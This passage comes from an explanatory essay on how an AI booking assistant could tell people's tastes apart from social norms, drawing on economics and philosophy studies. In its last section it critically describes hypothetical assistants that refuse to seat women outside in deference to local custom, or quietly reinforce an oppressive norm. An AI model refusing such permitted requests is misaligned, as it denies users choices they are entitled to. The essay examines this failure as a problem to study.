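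To express avoidance in dollars, the researchers measured how strongly people respond to money at the door. They ran a companion experiment that offered households $0, $5 or $10 to complete a survey. In their fitted model, each dollar at stake changes the chance of opening the door by about 4 percentage points. They also estimate that only 34% of households noticed and remembered the flyer. If refusing costs $S$ dollars, the flyer should lower the share of doors opened by roughly $0.04 \times 0.34 \times S$. A fall of 4 points makes $S$ about $2.90.

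The full model also uses the sizes of the gifts and allows for households that stay in because they want to give. It estimates the cost of saying no at $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the distant charity. The shortcut's estimate for the distant charity is about $2.70, nearly twice as much, so the lower figure depends a good deal on the model's other inputs and assumptions, including that the cost of refusing is the same for everyone and that a $10 gift removes the pressure entirely.

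DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of households did not want to support either charity, and that half of those who gave would rather have avoided the visit. On average, a visit for the hospital left the household $1.10 worse off and raised 24 cents after costs. An observer who assumed that everyone who gave enjoyed giving would have concluded that the visits benefited the givers. The assistant made a similar mistake when it told the council that lifting the terrace rule was worth nothing to Berta.

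People were probably avoiding a moral demand and not a tedious conversation. Anyone who wanted to give and disliked only the conversation could have sent money by post or online, but only one household did. The flyer probably did not make the charities look disreputable either, since that should have reduced large gifts as well as small ones, and only small gifts fell. In a 2012 post on the Oxford University Press blog, the researchers conjecture that the results extend to other high-pressure appeals, such as phone campaigns and charity auctions, but less to letters.

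The estimate measures the burden a visitor's presence places on people who would refuse. It would be too low if embarrassment kept some reluctant households from ticking the box.

### Paying people to agree

The assistant could also measure the norm directly, without observing how people behave when it does or doesn't apply. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber described dictator games to 199 people and asked them to rate each possible choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They then picked one choice at random and paid each rater $5 or $10 if her rating of it matched the most common one in her session. This gave raters a reason to report what they thought others would say rather than their own opinions.

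Some raters read about an ordinary game in which the dictator starts with $10 and can give. Others read about a game in which both players start with $5 and the dictator can give or take. Both games allow the same final splits, but the raters judged them differently. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average ratings were:

| Final split (dictator, other player) | Dictator starts with $10 | Each starts with $5 |
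|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Then 106 other people played one of the games for real money, under a procedure that kept their choices secret even from the researchers. Krupka and Weber fitted these choices with the softmax rule and the value

$$V(a) = w_m\, m(a) + w_N\, N(a)$$

where $m(a)$ is the money the dictator keeps, $N(a)$ is the average rating of the action, and the weights $w_m$ and $w_N$ came out at 0.656 and 1.858. By these weights, moving from the worst possible rating to the best is worth $2 \times 1.858/0.656$, or $5.66. That is what the average player would give up to do what others call very appropriate instead of what they call very inappropriate.

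In the ordinary game, a dictator who keeps everything instead of splitting evenly gains $5, which adds 3.28 to the value, while the worse rating subtracts 3.10. The formula therefore predicts that slightly more people will keep everything than split evenly. In the taking game, the worse rating subtracts 3.40, so the formula predicts that more people will split evenly than keep everything. The observed counts were 16 people keeping everything and 8 splitting evenly in the ordinary game, compared with 16 and 18 in the taking game. The formula predicts the direction of the shift correctly but underestimates how many people in the ordinary game choose $10 over an even split.

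This evidence separates the two motives because both games offer the same splits. Anyone who cared only about the amounts would choose the same way in each, so any change in behaviour must have another cause, and the ratings measure a plausible one.

Krupka and Weber also fitted the formula to data from two earlier experiments. The amount came to $5.68 in one that Weber had run with other colleagues but only $2.67 in the other, so it varies more than their description of it as fairly constant suggests. In Weber's earlier experiment, dictators could leave the game with $10 and the other person would learn nothing about it. On average, raters scored leaving at −0.07, and staying and keeping everything at about −0.80. People therefore tend to see leaving quietly as only mildly improper, which helps to explain why it is so popular.

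At the café, ratings could distinguish a rule from a shared dislike. If the women simply dislike the terrace, few people will expect others to call a woman improper for sitting there. But a rating alone doesn't show how much any one woman cares about the norm. To learn that, the assistant needs occasions with different ratings, as in the two games.

Suppose the townspeople rate sitting indoors at 0.9 every day. They rate a woman on the terrace at −0.9 on ordinary days and at 0.3 on feast days, when they relax the rule. The gap in ratings is 1.8 on ordinary days and 0.6 on feast days. Berta sits outside on 4.7% of her ordinary visits and 73.1% of her feast-day visits, so her log odds of sitting outside are −3 and +1. Her log odds rise by 4 when the gap shrinks by 1.2, so her weight on the norm is 4/1.2, or 3.33. The norm therefore lowers her log odds by 6 on ordinary days and 2 on feast days,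 and her taste for the terrace is +3. Elena sits outside on 4.7% of both kinds of visit, so her weight on the norm is 0 and her taste is −3. This assumes that the terrace is equally pleasant on both kinds of day, which may be false because of the brass band.

The choices in the two games were secret, so the weight on the ratings can't come from fear of being found out. It must include private motives like Clara's, which the empty square would miss.

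The ratings will show strong disapproval in a town where everyone wrongly thinks the others disapprove, because raters earn money for predicting what others will say. Those ratings are the right ones for predicting what Berta will do, since she acts on the same belief, but they are not evidence that anyone endorses the rule. Raters could also match one another on something other than propriety, such as what most people do. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) report in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* that ratings for the dictator game are stable whether dictators, recipients or uninvolved people supply them, but the men and women of the café town might agree less in their ratings of the terrace.

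### A different companion

People also act against their own tastes out of concern for the people they are with. Villin and Dimitrakakis, whose spiteful chefs showed how badly a helper can do when it mixes up social and personal motives, prove when observation can separate the two. In their model, agent $i$ in a group of $n$ acts on

$$R_i = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k(s,a_k)$$

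Here $s$ is the situation, $a_i$ is the agent's own action, $r_i$ is its intrinsic reward and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism level, which is negative for spiteful agents like the chefs and positive for kind ones.

A simpler case shows why it helps to see someone with different companions. Suppose a woman picks a table to share with a companion, in a town with no rule. Her own taste for the terrace is +1, and she gives her companion's taste half the weight of her own. With a companion at +3, the terrace is worth $1+1.5=2.5$ to her, and with one at −3 it is worth $1-1.5=-0.5$. If the assistant saw her only with the first companion, it could not tell her from a woman who values the terrace at 2.5 and ignores her companions. Once it has seen her with both, it can average the two values to get her taste, +1, and divide the difference between them, 3, by the difference between the companions' tastes,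 6, to get her altruism, 0.5.

The theorem covers agents that interact over time and whose rewards are all unknown at the start. An observer can recover every agent's altruism exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, by seeing each agent in two groups that differ enough. Roughly, the other members must behave so differently in the two groups that the same action by the agent leads to different consequences. Otherwise, the recovery fails. One extra agent can be enough, since three chefs who work in pairs, for example, can form three pairings that show each chef with two partners.

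Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this on randomly generated games with three players drawn from a pool of four agents. They scaled errors so that random guessing scores 1. With the same total amount of data, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when it learned from several groups and 0.352 when it learned from one. Its error in estimating intrinsic rewards was about seven times smaller with several groups. Another of their methods did almost as well with a single group, at 0.059, but was less reliable in games with four players. All the data were simulated, and they acknowledge that it is hard in practice to check whether groups differ enough.

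The theorem doesn't yet separate tastes from norms, because the model has no norm in it. Suppose we add the terrace rule to the example, with a penalty of 6 for breaking it. The woman's two values become −3.5 and −6.5. The gap is still 3, so the assistant still infers her altruism correctly. But the average is now −5, which it records as her taste. This happens because the model lets intrinsic reward depend in any way on the situation and the agent's own action, and a penalty for sitting outside depends only on those. However many companions she has, the penalty remains part of the estimated intrinsic reward.

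The model could make a different mistake when the rule depends on who is present. If the town lets a woman sit outside with her husband but not with her sister, her choices will vary with her companion for a reason unrelated to altruism, but the model would have to attribute the difference to her companions' tastes or to how much she weighs those tastes. Extending the result to norms would require a separate term for the rule and observations of groups in which the rule differs, such as foreigners who have never heard of it. Applying the model to real people would also require relaxing its assumptions that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

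### Questions without names

The assistant could ask Berta whether she likes the terrace, but she may fear that her answer will reach her mother-in-law. An anonymous questionnaire helps if she trusts it. A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researcher who collects it.

To run a list experiment, researchers randomly divide the women of the town into two groups. One group reads four ordinary statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each woman reports only how many are true of her. The other group does the same with those four statements plus a fifth, "I would enjoy sitting on the terrace if nobody minded". If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.4, the difference of 0.5 means that about half the women would enjoy the terrace if nobody minded, though nobody can tell which ones.

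The secrecy makes the estimate less precise, because the answers about bicycles add noise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with two groups of 500 estimates the share with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Asking the same 1,000 women directly would give a standard error of 1.6 points, so a list experiment needs about 16 times as many people to be as precise. The list also doesn't hide the answer of a woman who reports that all five statements are true, and the estimate is valid only if adding the fifth statement doesn't change how women count the other four.

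Even an imprecise estimate of the town's tastes is useful, because the assistant had none when it watched the whole town. If a list experiment shows that about half the women would enjoy the terrace, the assistant can rule out a shared dislike. The probability of a rule, given that five women have each stayed indoors once, then rises from 0.46 to 0.78.

What the answers measure depends on the wording of the question. "Would you enjoy the terrace if nobody minded?" is about $r$, "Is it right that women stay indoors?" is about endorsement, and "Would your neighbours object?" is about what women believe others think. Comparing answers to the last two questions can show whether most people reject a rule that they think others support. Only a question like the second can identify Dora, who likes the sun but gives it up in every town.

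Honest answers can still be wrong, since a woman who has never sat on a terrace may not know whether she would enjoy it. Researchers also have to suspect a rule before they can ask about it, and the question may not occur to them in a town where nobody remembers a woman sitting on the terrace.

### Tastes, rule and cost in one formula

The assistant can combine these kinds of evidence if its formula has a place for each quantity. Let $z$ be 1 in a town that has the rule and 0 in one that doesn't, and let $w$ be 1 when others are watching and 0 when they aren't. The value of the terrace to woman $i$ is then

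$$V_i(\text{terrace}) = r_i - z\,(p_i + w\,v_i)$$

The norm cost now has two parts, $v_i$, which depends on being seen, and $p_i$, which she feels even when she is alone. The whole town shares the rule, but the taste and the two costs are specific to each woman. If Berta is also choosing for a companion, the assistant can add her altruism level times the companion's taste.

The evidence bears on the formula as follows:

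| Evidence | What it determines | What the assistant has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Watched visits at home | $r_i-p_i-v_i$ | There is a rule ($z=1$) |
| Unwatched visits at home | $r_i-p_i$ | She likes the terrace as much when it is empty |
| Visits in a town without the rule | $r_i$ | She leaves both costs behind |
| The fare she will pay to reach another terrace | $r_i$, in money | She goes only for the terrace |
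| Ratings of propriety, or scoldings | $z$ | People are judging the terrace and nothing else |
| Anonymous answers | How $r$ varies across the town | Women are honest and know their own tastes |
| Choices with different companions | Her altruism | The rule is the same with every companion |

The first three rows are enough to work out one woman's numbers. Visits to the city give $r_i$. Subtracting the value for unwatched visits at home gives $p_i$, and subtracting the value for watched visits from that for unwatched ones gives $v_i$. Here is how often the four women sit outside in each setting:

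| | Home, watched | Home, alone | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.01% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Berta | 4.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Clara | 4.7% | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| Dora | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The assistant gets Ana, Berta and Clara right. It wrongly records Dora as disliking terraces and giving the rule no weight, because she stays committed to the rule in the city, where the formula assumes that a norm cost no longer applies.

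The formula's results can also show that it leaves something out. The shy woman who hates being looked at sits outside when she is alone at home but stays indoors in the city, where people would see her. The formula gives $r=-3$, $v=6$ and $p=-6$ for her, as though the town's rule encouraged her to sit outside whenever nobody was there. A negative private cost makes no sense for a prohibition, so the assistant should look for another explanation.

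Few women will make all three kinds of visit, and the estimates are rough even for those who do. With 100 visits in each setting, the standard error of Clara's $p$ is about 0.7. To partly make up for the missing data, the assistant can estimate how large $p$ and $v$ usually are from women who travel or visit the café at quiet hours, and use those estimates as its starting beliefs about women who do neither. This will mislead it if the women who travel are the ones who mind the rule most, or who never cared about it.

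If Berta has never left town or been alone in the square, the assistant should estimate about a 50% chance that she likes terraces, and say so instead of booking her a table indoors. If it lets her choose a table on her first day in the city and she sits outside, the chance rises to 95%, provided she no longer follows the rule there.

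## What if a person has come to want what the norm demands?

Flora grew up in the café town, has never sat on the terrace and doesn't want to. She stays indoors even when the square is empty. On trips to the city she picks a table inside, and she wouldn't pay a bus fare to reach some other terrace. When a friend she trusts asks whether she would like to sit outside if nobody minded, she truthfully says no.

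The formula that separates tastes from norm costs gives Flora a taste of −3 and no private cost, the same as Ana, who would dislike terraces in any town. But suppose Flora would have liked terraces if she had grown up in a town without the rule. Then the assistant is right about what she wants, but she wants it only because of the norm.

A person has internalised a norm when she follows it from an inner motive, whether or not anyone is watching. Clara and Dora have internalised the terrace rule and still like the sun. Flora has internalised it so thoroughly that the liking is gone. Her present taste is a sum:

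$$r_{\text{now}} = r_0 + d$$

$r_0$ is the taste she would have had without the rule, and $d$ is the change that came from growing up under it. The sum is $3-6$ for Flora and $-3+0$ for Ana, so the assistant observes $-3$ in both cases. Following Flora to the city doesn't help the way it did with Berta, because $d$ is part of Flora's taste wherever she lives.

Norms can change what people want within months, as they did for the male students at Princeton, and Tan and Ong's participants expected people's desires to depend on the norms around them. Economists have studied how much of a norm people keep after they leave the place where it was in force.

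### Parking without fines

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York park illegally and ignore the tickets. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million in fines. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared the unpaid tickets of officials from 149 countries with an index of corruption in each home country, built from surveys of experts and investors. The diplomats all worked in the same part of the city, with no enforcement, so the differences between them should come largely from something they brought from home.

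Egypt's diplomats averaged 141 unpaid violations each per year and Nigeria's 59, while Norway's, Sweden's and Japan's had none. In the fitted model, going from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's lowers violations by about 80%. But the raw correlation between the corruption ranking and violations per diplomat is only 0.18, and Kuwait, the worst offender at 249, scores better than average on corruption.

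In late 2002 the city began to strip the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by over 98%. We can put both effects roughly on the café's scale. If parking illegally is an uncommon choice, the logarithm of how often people do it changes almost one for one with its value. The gap between Nigeria and Norway is then about 1.6, and the effect of threatening to take the plates is about 4.4.

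Some diplomats may also have parked legally because they feared trouble at home. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of this and found few. A search of 504 European news outlets turned up only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, nearly all of them about the general problem. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting did not leave sooner than others. The researchers acknowledge that neither check is conclusive, and that if sanctions at home do matter, the tickets measure a country's tolerance of corruption more than a diplomat's own values.

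Diplomats may also have behaved better in a country they liked. Fisman and Miguel's *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study, found more violations among officials from countries with less favourable views of the United States, but the 2007 article reports that this result does not hold up under its main statistical method. Governments might also send different sorts of people to New York, though the researchers doubt that this matters much.

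Even if the norm explanation is right, a Norwegian diplomat's clean record doesn't show whether he wants the space in front of the fire hydrant but drives on, as Clara would, or whether it never occurs to him to want it.

The study weakens the case for using visits to the city to measure a woman's taste, since some diplomats kept to their home rules thousands of miles away. Violations also rose the longer a diplomat stayed. The proportional rise was steepest among diplomats from low-corruption countries, but the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with himself. They put the average rise at 8.4% a month. However, they seem to have measured time on a logarithmic scale, in which case the figure means about 6% more violations for each doubling of time in New York.

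A woman who moves to the city may book indoors for months and then gradually start booking outdoors. She may be growing less concerned about breaking an old norm, or she may be coming to prefer being outside, and her bookings would look the same either way.

### The daughters of immigrants

The diplomats had grown up under the norms that the study attributes to them, but the women whom Fernández and Fogli (2009) studied in *Culture* had not. The sample, drawn from the 1970 US census, was 6,774 married women aged 30 to 40 who were born in the United States to fathers born abroad. Fernández and Fogli tested whether the women's working hours and number of children followed the 1950 pattern in their fathers' countries.

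That pattern depends on a country's economy and laws as well as on its people's ideas about women's roles. But the daughters lived in the United States, so their fathers' countries should affect them only through preferences and beliefs. Among women of similar age and education in the same metropolitan area, with similar husbands, daughters worked about 43 more minutes a week for each additional 10 percentage points of female employment in the father's country. They had 0.22 more children for each additional child in that country's fertility rate.

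Gay (2023), in *Culture*, a replication with the same main title, rebuilt the sample almost exactly and confirmed these figures. He then ran the same analysis on two other samples drawn from the same census, which should have given similar answers. To make the samples comparable, he controlled for region instead of metropolitan area:

| Census sample | Women | Extra work per week, for 10 points more female employment | Extra children, for one more child in the father's country's rate |
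|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 6,768 | 46 minutes | 0.22 |
| Second | 6,694 | 19 minutes | 0.16 |
| Third | 6,804 | 16 minutes | 0.17 |
| All three | 20,266 | 27 minutes | 0.18 |

The fertility result holds in every sample. The result for work is statistically indistinguishable from zero in the second and third samples, and Gay found that the original sample was an unusually favourable draw. He also found that, without the daughters of Mexican fathers, the fertility effect in the original sample shrinks to 0.13 and is no longer statistically significant.

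Separate evidence supports the work result. In *The Transmission of Women's Fertility, Human Capital, and Work Orientation*, Blau, Kahn and colleagues used later surveys and several censuses and found that second-generation women's fertility, education and work all followed the levels of the immigrant generation. For fertility and work, the levels among immigrant women from the mother's country were generally a stronger predictor than the levels among those from the father's, as one would expect if daughters pick up these habits at home.

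Economists usually assume that such studies understate the effect of culture, because emigrants are not typical of the countries they leave and parents are only one influence on a child. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2025), in *Migration and the epidemiological approach*, argue that studies relying on self-reported ancestry can instead overstate it. Nearly half of native-born Americans report no ancestry that can be matched to a particular foreign country, and those who do may be the ones most attached to its customs. This criticism largely doesn't apply to the 2009 study, which used fathers' birthplaces, but it does apply to a 2006 paper on fertility, also by Fernández and Fogli. When Bertoli and colleagues re-examined that paper, the effect held for the second and third generations but weakened considerably by the fourth.

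On this evidence, a norm can shape behaviour for a generation or two after a family has left the place that enforced it. The census doesn't record the reasons for that behaviour. One daughter may have four children because she loves a full house, and another because her mother keeps asking when she will have the next one. The estimate combines preferences and beliefs, which we would want to separate in Flora's case.

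### If the rule produced the want

When the town council asked what lifting the rule was worth, the assistant wrongly answered "nothing" for Berta. That answer is correct for Flora, because she would stay indoors either way. A council that considered only whether people get what they want could conclude that a town of people like Flora loses nothing by keeping the rule.

The political theorist Jon Elster raised this problem in 1983. In the fable that gives Elster's *Sour Grapes* its title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. Applied to the café, his argument runs:

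1. If only satisfied wants matter, barring someone from a thing she doesn't want costs her nothing.
2. Flora doesn't want to sit on the terrace.
3. She doesn't want to because the rule has always kept her off it.
4. A restriction can't be justified by a want that the restriction itself produced.

The council therefore can't cite Flora's indifference to defend the rule. This doesn't mean that Flora is wrong about her own tastes, or that anyone should seat her outside.

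The fourth premise is the most open to attack, because people regularly adjust their wants to fit their circumstances, often wisely. Someone who loses a leg and takes up chess is not showing sour grapes. Elster accepts this and approves of people who knowingly adjust their aims to their limits, which he calls character planning. In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), Tore Sandven goes further and denies any basic conflict between being autonomous and adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve.

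If some adaptation is harmless, Elster needs a way to pick out the bad kind. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three suggestions in his work and rejects each of them:

- Sour grapes just happen to a person, while character planning is something she does. But both processes have causes.
- Sour grapes work unconsciously. But so do hunger and tiredness, and nobody thinks that wanting dinner threatens a person's autonomy.
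- In character planning, a person's wants about her own wants are in charge. Against this, Colburn uses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. The reluctance to wash up looks more like her own than the wish to be rid of it.

Friedman's example also makes it less clear what Dora, who likes the sun but thinks the rule is right, really wants. If the town taught her that judgement, her liking for the sun may be the part of her that the rule did not shape, rather than a passing temptation that conflicts with her real preference.

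Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning an explanation that the person herself is necessarily unaware of. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach. To test whether Flora's dislike of terraces is adaptive in this sense, someone could tell her that women raised elsewhere often like them, and that the rule is probably why she doesn't. If her dislike is like the fox's belief, it should start to seem odd to her. If she has simply grown used to the shade, she may accept the explanation and still prefer to sit indoors. In that case the influence was not covert, and by Colburn's standard she is still autonomous. The council still couldn't use her taste to defend the rule, because Elster's fourth premise concerns where the want came from, not whether she knows its origin.

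Flora's other tastes might also give an observer a clue. *Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox still likes ripe grapes in general and has turned only against the ones he can't reach. If Flora loves her own balcony, picnics in the park and watching people go by, but claims to dislike the terrace, something other than taste probably explains the claim. Consistent tastes wouldn't rule out the norm's influence, though, since a strict enough upbringing could have put her off balconies as well.

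A person who knowingly changes her desires may still lack autonomy. For example, a woman may decide to stop wanting things because wanting them hurts. Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, counts this kind of deliberate resignation to oppression among the ways a person can lose autonomy.

### A list of what people are owed

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum avoids deciding which wants have been distorted by norms. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a dry district of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but who apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. She reasons that if people can be content while hungry, contentment can't be the test of whether a society treats them justly.

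Her test is a list of ten central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, whether or not they currently want to. They include bodily health, moving freely from place to place, and living without humiliation. In her view, society should secure the opportunity for each of them for everyone, up to some threshold, but people may decline to use it, as when a person with enough food chooses to fast.

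By this standard the terrace rule wrongs Flora as much as it wrongs Berta, since neither can sit in the square without being shamed. If the council lifts the rule, Flora still doesn't have to sit outside, and the assistant can go on finding her a table indoors.

One objection is that somebody has to write the list. Nussbaum presents hers as open to revision through discussion across cultures, and she gives informed desires a supporting role in defending it. That helps, but relying on informed desires brings back the problem of deciding which desires are informed enough to count.

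Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), worries that when a woman's wants fall short of such a list, people tend to conclude that something is wrong with her ability to choose. Yet many women who go along with an oppressive norm are making the best bargain available to them. The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti described households in which a young bride puts up with years of hard service partly because she will one day have authority over her own daughters-in-law. Berta may stay off the terrace because her mother-in-law looks after the children. Khader thinks it is disrespectful to treat women like these as unable to judge their own interests. It also leads a helper to try to change their minds when he should change their options, perhaps by finding Berta other childcare.

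Defenders of Nussbaum can reply that her list concerns what a society owes Flora and is not a judgment of Flora's competence. That seems right, and Khader also accepts a standard of this kind, based on an idea of basic human flourishing. She regards a want as suspect if it conflicts with that flourishing, it arose in bad conditions, and the person would probably revise it in better ones. But she thinks outsiders should find out whether this is so by talking with the person. Her objection therefore applies much more to using the list to overrule a woman than to using it to criticise the rule.

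The idea of a bargain also doesn't fit everyone. Berta could say what she gets in return for staying indoors, but Flora couldn't, because she isn't aware of giving anything up.

### Three questions about Flora

Asking what Flora "really" wants can mean asking any of three questions, and a learner that stores one number for her can't record a separate answer to each.

Data can show reasonably well what she wants now. Her choices in the city and in the empty square, the fares she will pay and her private answers all fit a value of −3. They don't show whether she would enjoy the terrace if she tried it. A week of coffee outdoors would settle that, but it might also change her tastes. If she came home fond of terraces, nobody could tell whether she had discovered a taste she already had or acquired it that week.

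No observation of Flora can show what she would want if the norm had never existed, because she grew up only with it. Comparing groups gives a partial answer. Suppose that 50% of women raised in a similar town without the rule like terraces, and that 20% of women raised in the café town do. If the rule never made any woman fonder of terraces, then 30 of every 100 women in the café town lost a liking they would otherwise have had. They are among the 80 who now dislike terraces, so the chance that Flora is one of them is 30/80, or 37.5%. If the rule also made some women like terraces, the chance could be as high as 62.5%. More data would make the 50% and 20% figures more precise, but it would not narrow the range from 37.5% to 62.5%.

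The calculation also depends on which town we compare against. A girl raised without the terrace rule would have grown up under other customs, perhaps ones that made a woman who sat indoors on a fine day seem stuck-up. No upbringing is free of norms, so the question has a definite answer only once we specify what would have replaced the rule.

People can ask a person whether she endorses the norm, but they should first make sure that she knows what her neighbours privately think and trusts that her answer will stay private. She might want the norm gone for her daughter's sake, or she might defend it.

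If Flora defends the rule, an interviewer can check whether she still holds that view after getting new information or spending a few months in the city. But he can't learn from her answers how much authority to give them, because the upbringing that shaped her taste may also have shaped her judgement. Nussbaum would lift the rule anyway, while Khader would want to keep talking to Flora.

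## How can a learning system turn an oppressive norm into a value?

Philosophers disagree about Flora, but the assistant still has to book her a table. It now books for most of the town, so its choices affect the terrace rule as well as reflect it.

The rule keeping women off the terrace is oppressive because women who like the sun lose something, the men lose nothing, and the women have no say. Nobody would write this rule into the assistant's goals, but the assistant can still come to act as if it were one of them, whether it has misread the rule or understood it perfectly.

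### Three ways to keep women indoors

Suppose the assistant keeps one number for how much each woman likes the terrace, and Berta's is −3. Its job is to give customers what they like, so it stops offering her the terrace. Under the rule, women sat outside on about one visit in 42. If the assistant makes nine bookings in ten and never puts a woman outside, the rate falls to about one visit in 420.

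If the neighbours then lose interest in the rule, women who book for themselves soon sit outside half the time. But they account for only a tenth of visits, so women sit outside on 5% of visits overall, not much more than the 2.4% when people still stared. The assistant's records keep confirming the −3 because they are full of tables it chose itself. The owner sees empty chairs and puts some of them away. By then the rule persists without anyone's disapproval, and an engineer who checked the assistant would find that customers accept nearly every table it offers.

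Better inference alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose another assistant has worked out that Berta likes the terrace and that she incurs a penalty of 6 for breaking the rule when others are watching. Its designers have told it to respect local custom, so it declines to book women outside. When the square was empty, Berta used to sit outside on 95.3% of her visits, which made an average visit worth 2.86 to her, and she now loses that. An assistant that only logged where women sat would do nearly as much damage if the neighbours could read the log, because Berta could no longer sit outside unobserved.

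The philosophers Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, criticise much of the work on such robots for assuming that norms describe good behaviour. They imagine a receptionist robot in western Europe that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces, because the people who chose its norms expect that at work. It offends some Muslim visitors, even though it would have learned its norm correctly. Another of their robots, which would also have learned its norm correctly, ignores any command that contains a swear word.

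An assistant can also reinforce the rule without misreading it or refusing anyone. It might seat women indoors to spare them stares, and people who saw them there would still infer a rule. The visitor who saw ten women indoors became 99% sure of a rule because she assumed they had made ten separate decisions. If one program booked nine of those tables, she saw only two decisions, one made by a woman and one by the program, which may have relied on data from years ago.

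Townspeople can also take the assistant's behaviour as a sign that their neighbours approve of the rule. Coggins and Steinert warn that a robot which upholds an unpopular norm may serve as "false evidence" that the norm is popular. People who dislike it would then feel more alone and talk about it less. Coggins and Steinert offer no experiment to support this, but economists have tested how much people's beliefs about one another's opinions matter, using a norm with far higher stakes than the one in the café example.

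### Four wives in a hundred

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an early 2018 survey of about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35, a sample meant to be nationally representative of that group. Of these men, 4% had a wife who worked outside the home, which is close to the rate at which Berta sits on the terrace. A learner that saw only what these households did would give such work a value of −3.2 by the café formula, and it could forecast next year's figure quite well.

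Yet 82% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 92% of them underestimated how many others agreed. The men answered anonymously online, but some might still have said what they thought a researcher wanted to hear. So the survey gave half of them a list experiment instead, which hid each man's answer. That method estimated support at 80%.

The main experiment had taken place a few months earlier, at a hotel in Riyadh, with 500 men in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area and knew, on average, 15 of the others. In private, 87% supported women's right to work outside the home. The men guessed, on average, that 63% of the others did, even though the most accurate guesser won a gift card.

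The researchers then showed half the men, chosen at random, their own session's actual answers. Every man could next take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. This choice mattered because husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since. In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work as interviewers. The women could interview people by phone from home, or in shopping malls for 20% more pay with travel costs covered. The company told half of the women about the 82%.

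| | Not told what others thought | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Woman chose the job in the malls | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Woman turned up for it | 15.3% | 26.5% |

The difference in wives' actual employment could be due to chance. The other differences are too large to attribute to chance, although husbands reported the three later outcomes for wives, and about a quarter of the original men are missing from that data. Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men who had guessed too low or exactly right, and did not detectably change among those who had guessed too high. The difference between those two effects is statistically uncertain.

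The women's choice is the most instructive result for a learner. Both groups chose between the same two jobs at the same pay, but one sentence about what young men think raised the log odds of choosing the malls by 0.8. At least that much of the apparent dislike of working outside the home therefore came from a belief about other people. Two-thirds of the informed women still chose to telephone from home, which put the log odds of choosing the malls at −0.7. They may have liked working from home better, or still doubted how their own families would react.

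The −3.2 therefore partly reflects a mistaken belief, but the study doesn't show what the value would be without that belief. The men said whether women should be *allowed* to work outside the home, and a man can support that without wanting his wife to do so. Two-thirds of the informed men took the gift card. Children or a shortage of suitable jobs may also have kept some women at home. Bursztyn and colleagues did not measure women's opinions, but they cite an older survey in which 92% of Saudi women favoured women working outside the home.

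*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put the same questions to male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh and largely confirmed the underestimate, but answers about how women's work affects family life followed a markedly different pattern. Correcting one belief may therefore leave other parts of the same norm unchanged.

A job service that learned women's tastes from this record would recommend telephone work from home, and most women would take it. In the Riyadh sample, 61% of the husbands said that their wives were working at the time of the experiment, but only 8% said that their wives worked outside the home. Few husbands described the work, but of the wives working from home whose jobs were described, about half did customer service by telephone and a fifth did data entry.

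A husband might also ask such a system what couples like his usually do. The truthful answer would be that 4% of wives work outside the home. Nobody has tested how that answer would affect him, but he would not learn from it that 82% of men like him support women's right to do so.

### Norms that need no reason

Someone presumably once had a reason to keep Saudi women at home, but a norm can also arise without a reason. This happened when Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with nobody to copy. At first, each learner picks about three candidate norms at random, follows them for 15 steps, and then picks again. The others assume that it already knows the norms, so they treat its guesses as knowledge. They become more likely to follow those norms themselves, and the first learner then sees them doing so.

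By the most natural reading of the published table, the learners adopted a useful duty for one of the roles to clean the river in about eight of 13 runs. In as many runs, they adopted a ban on moving whenever the river was more than 55% polluted, which would stop an agent from walking to the river to clean it.

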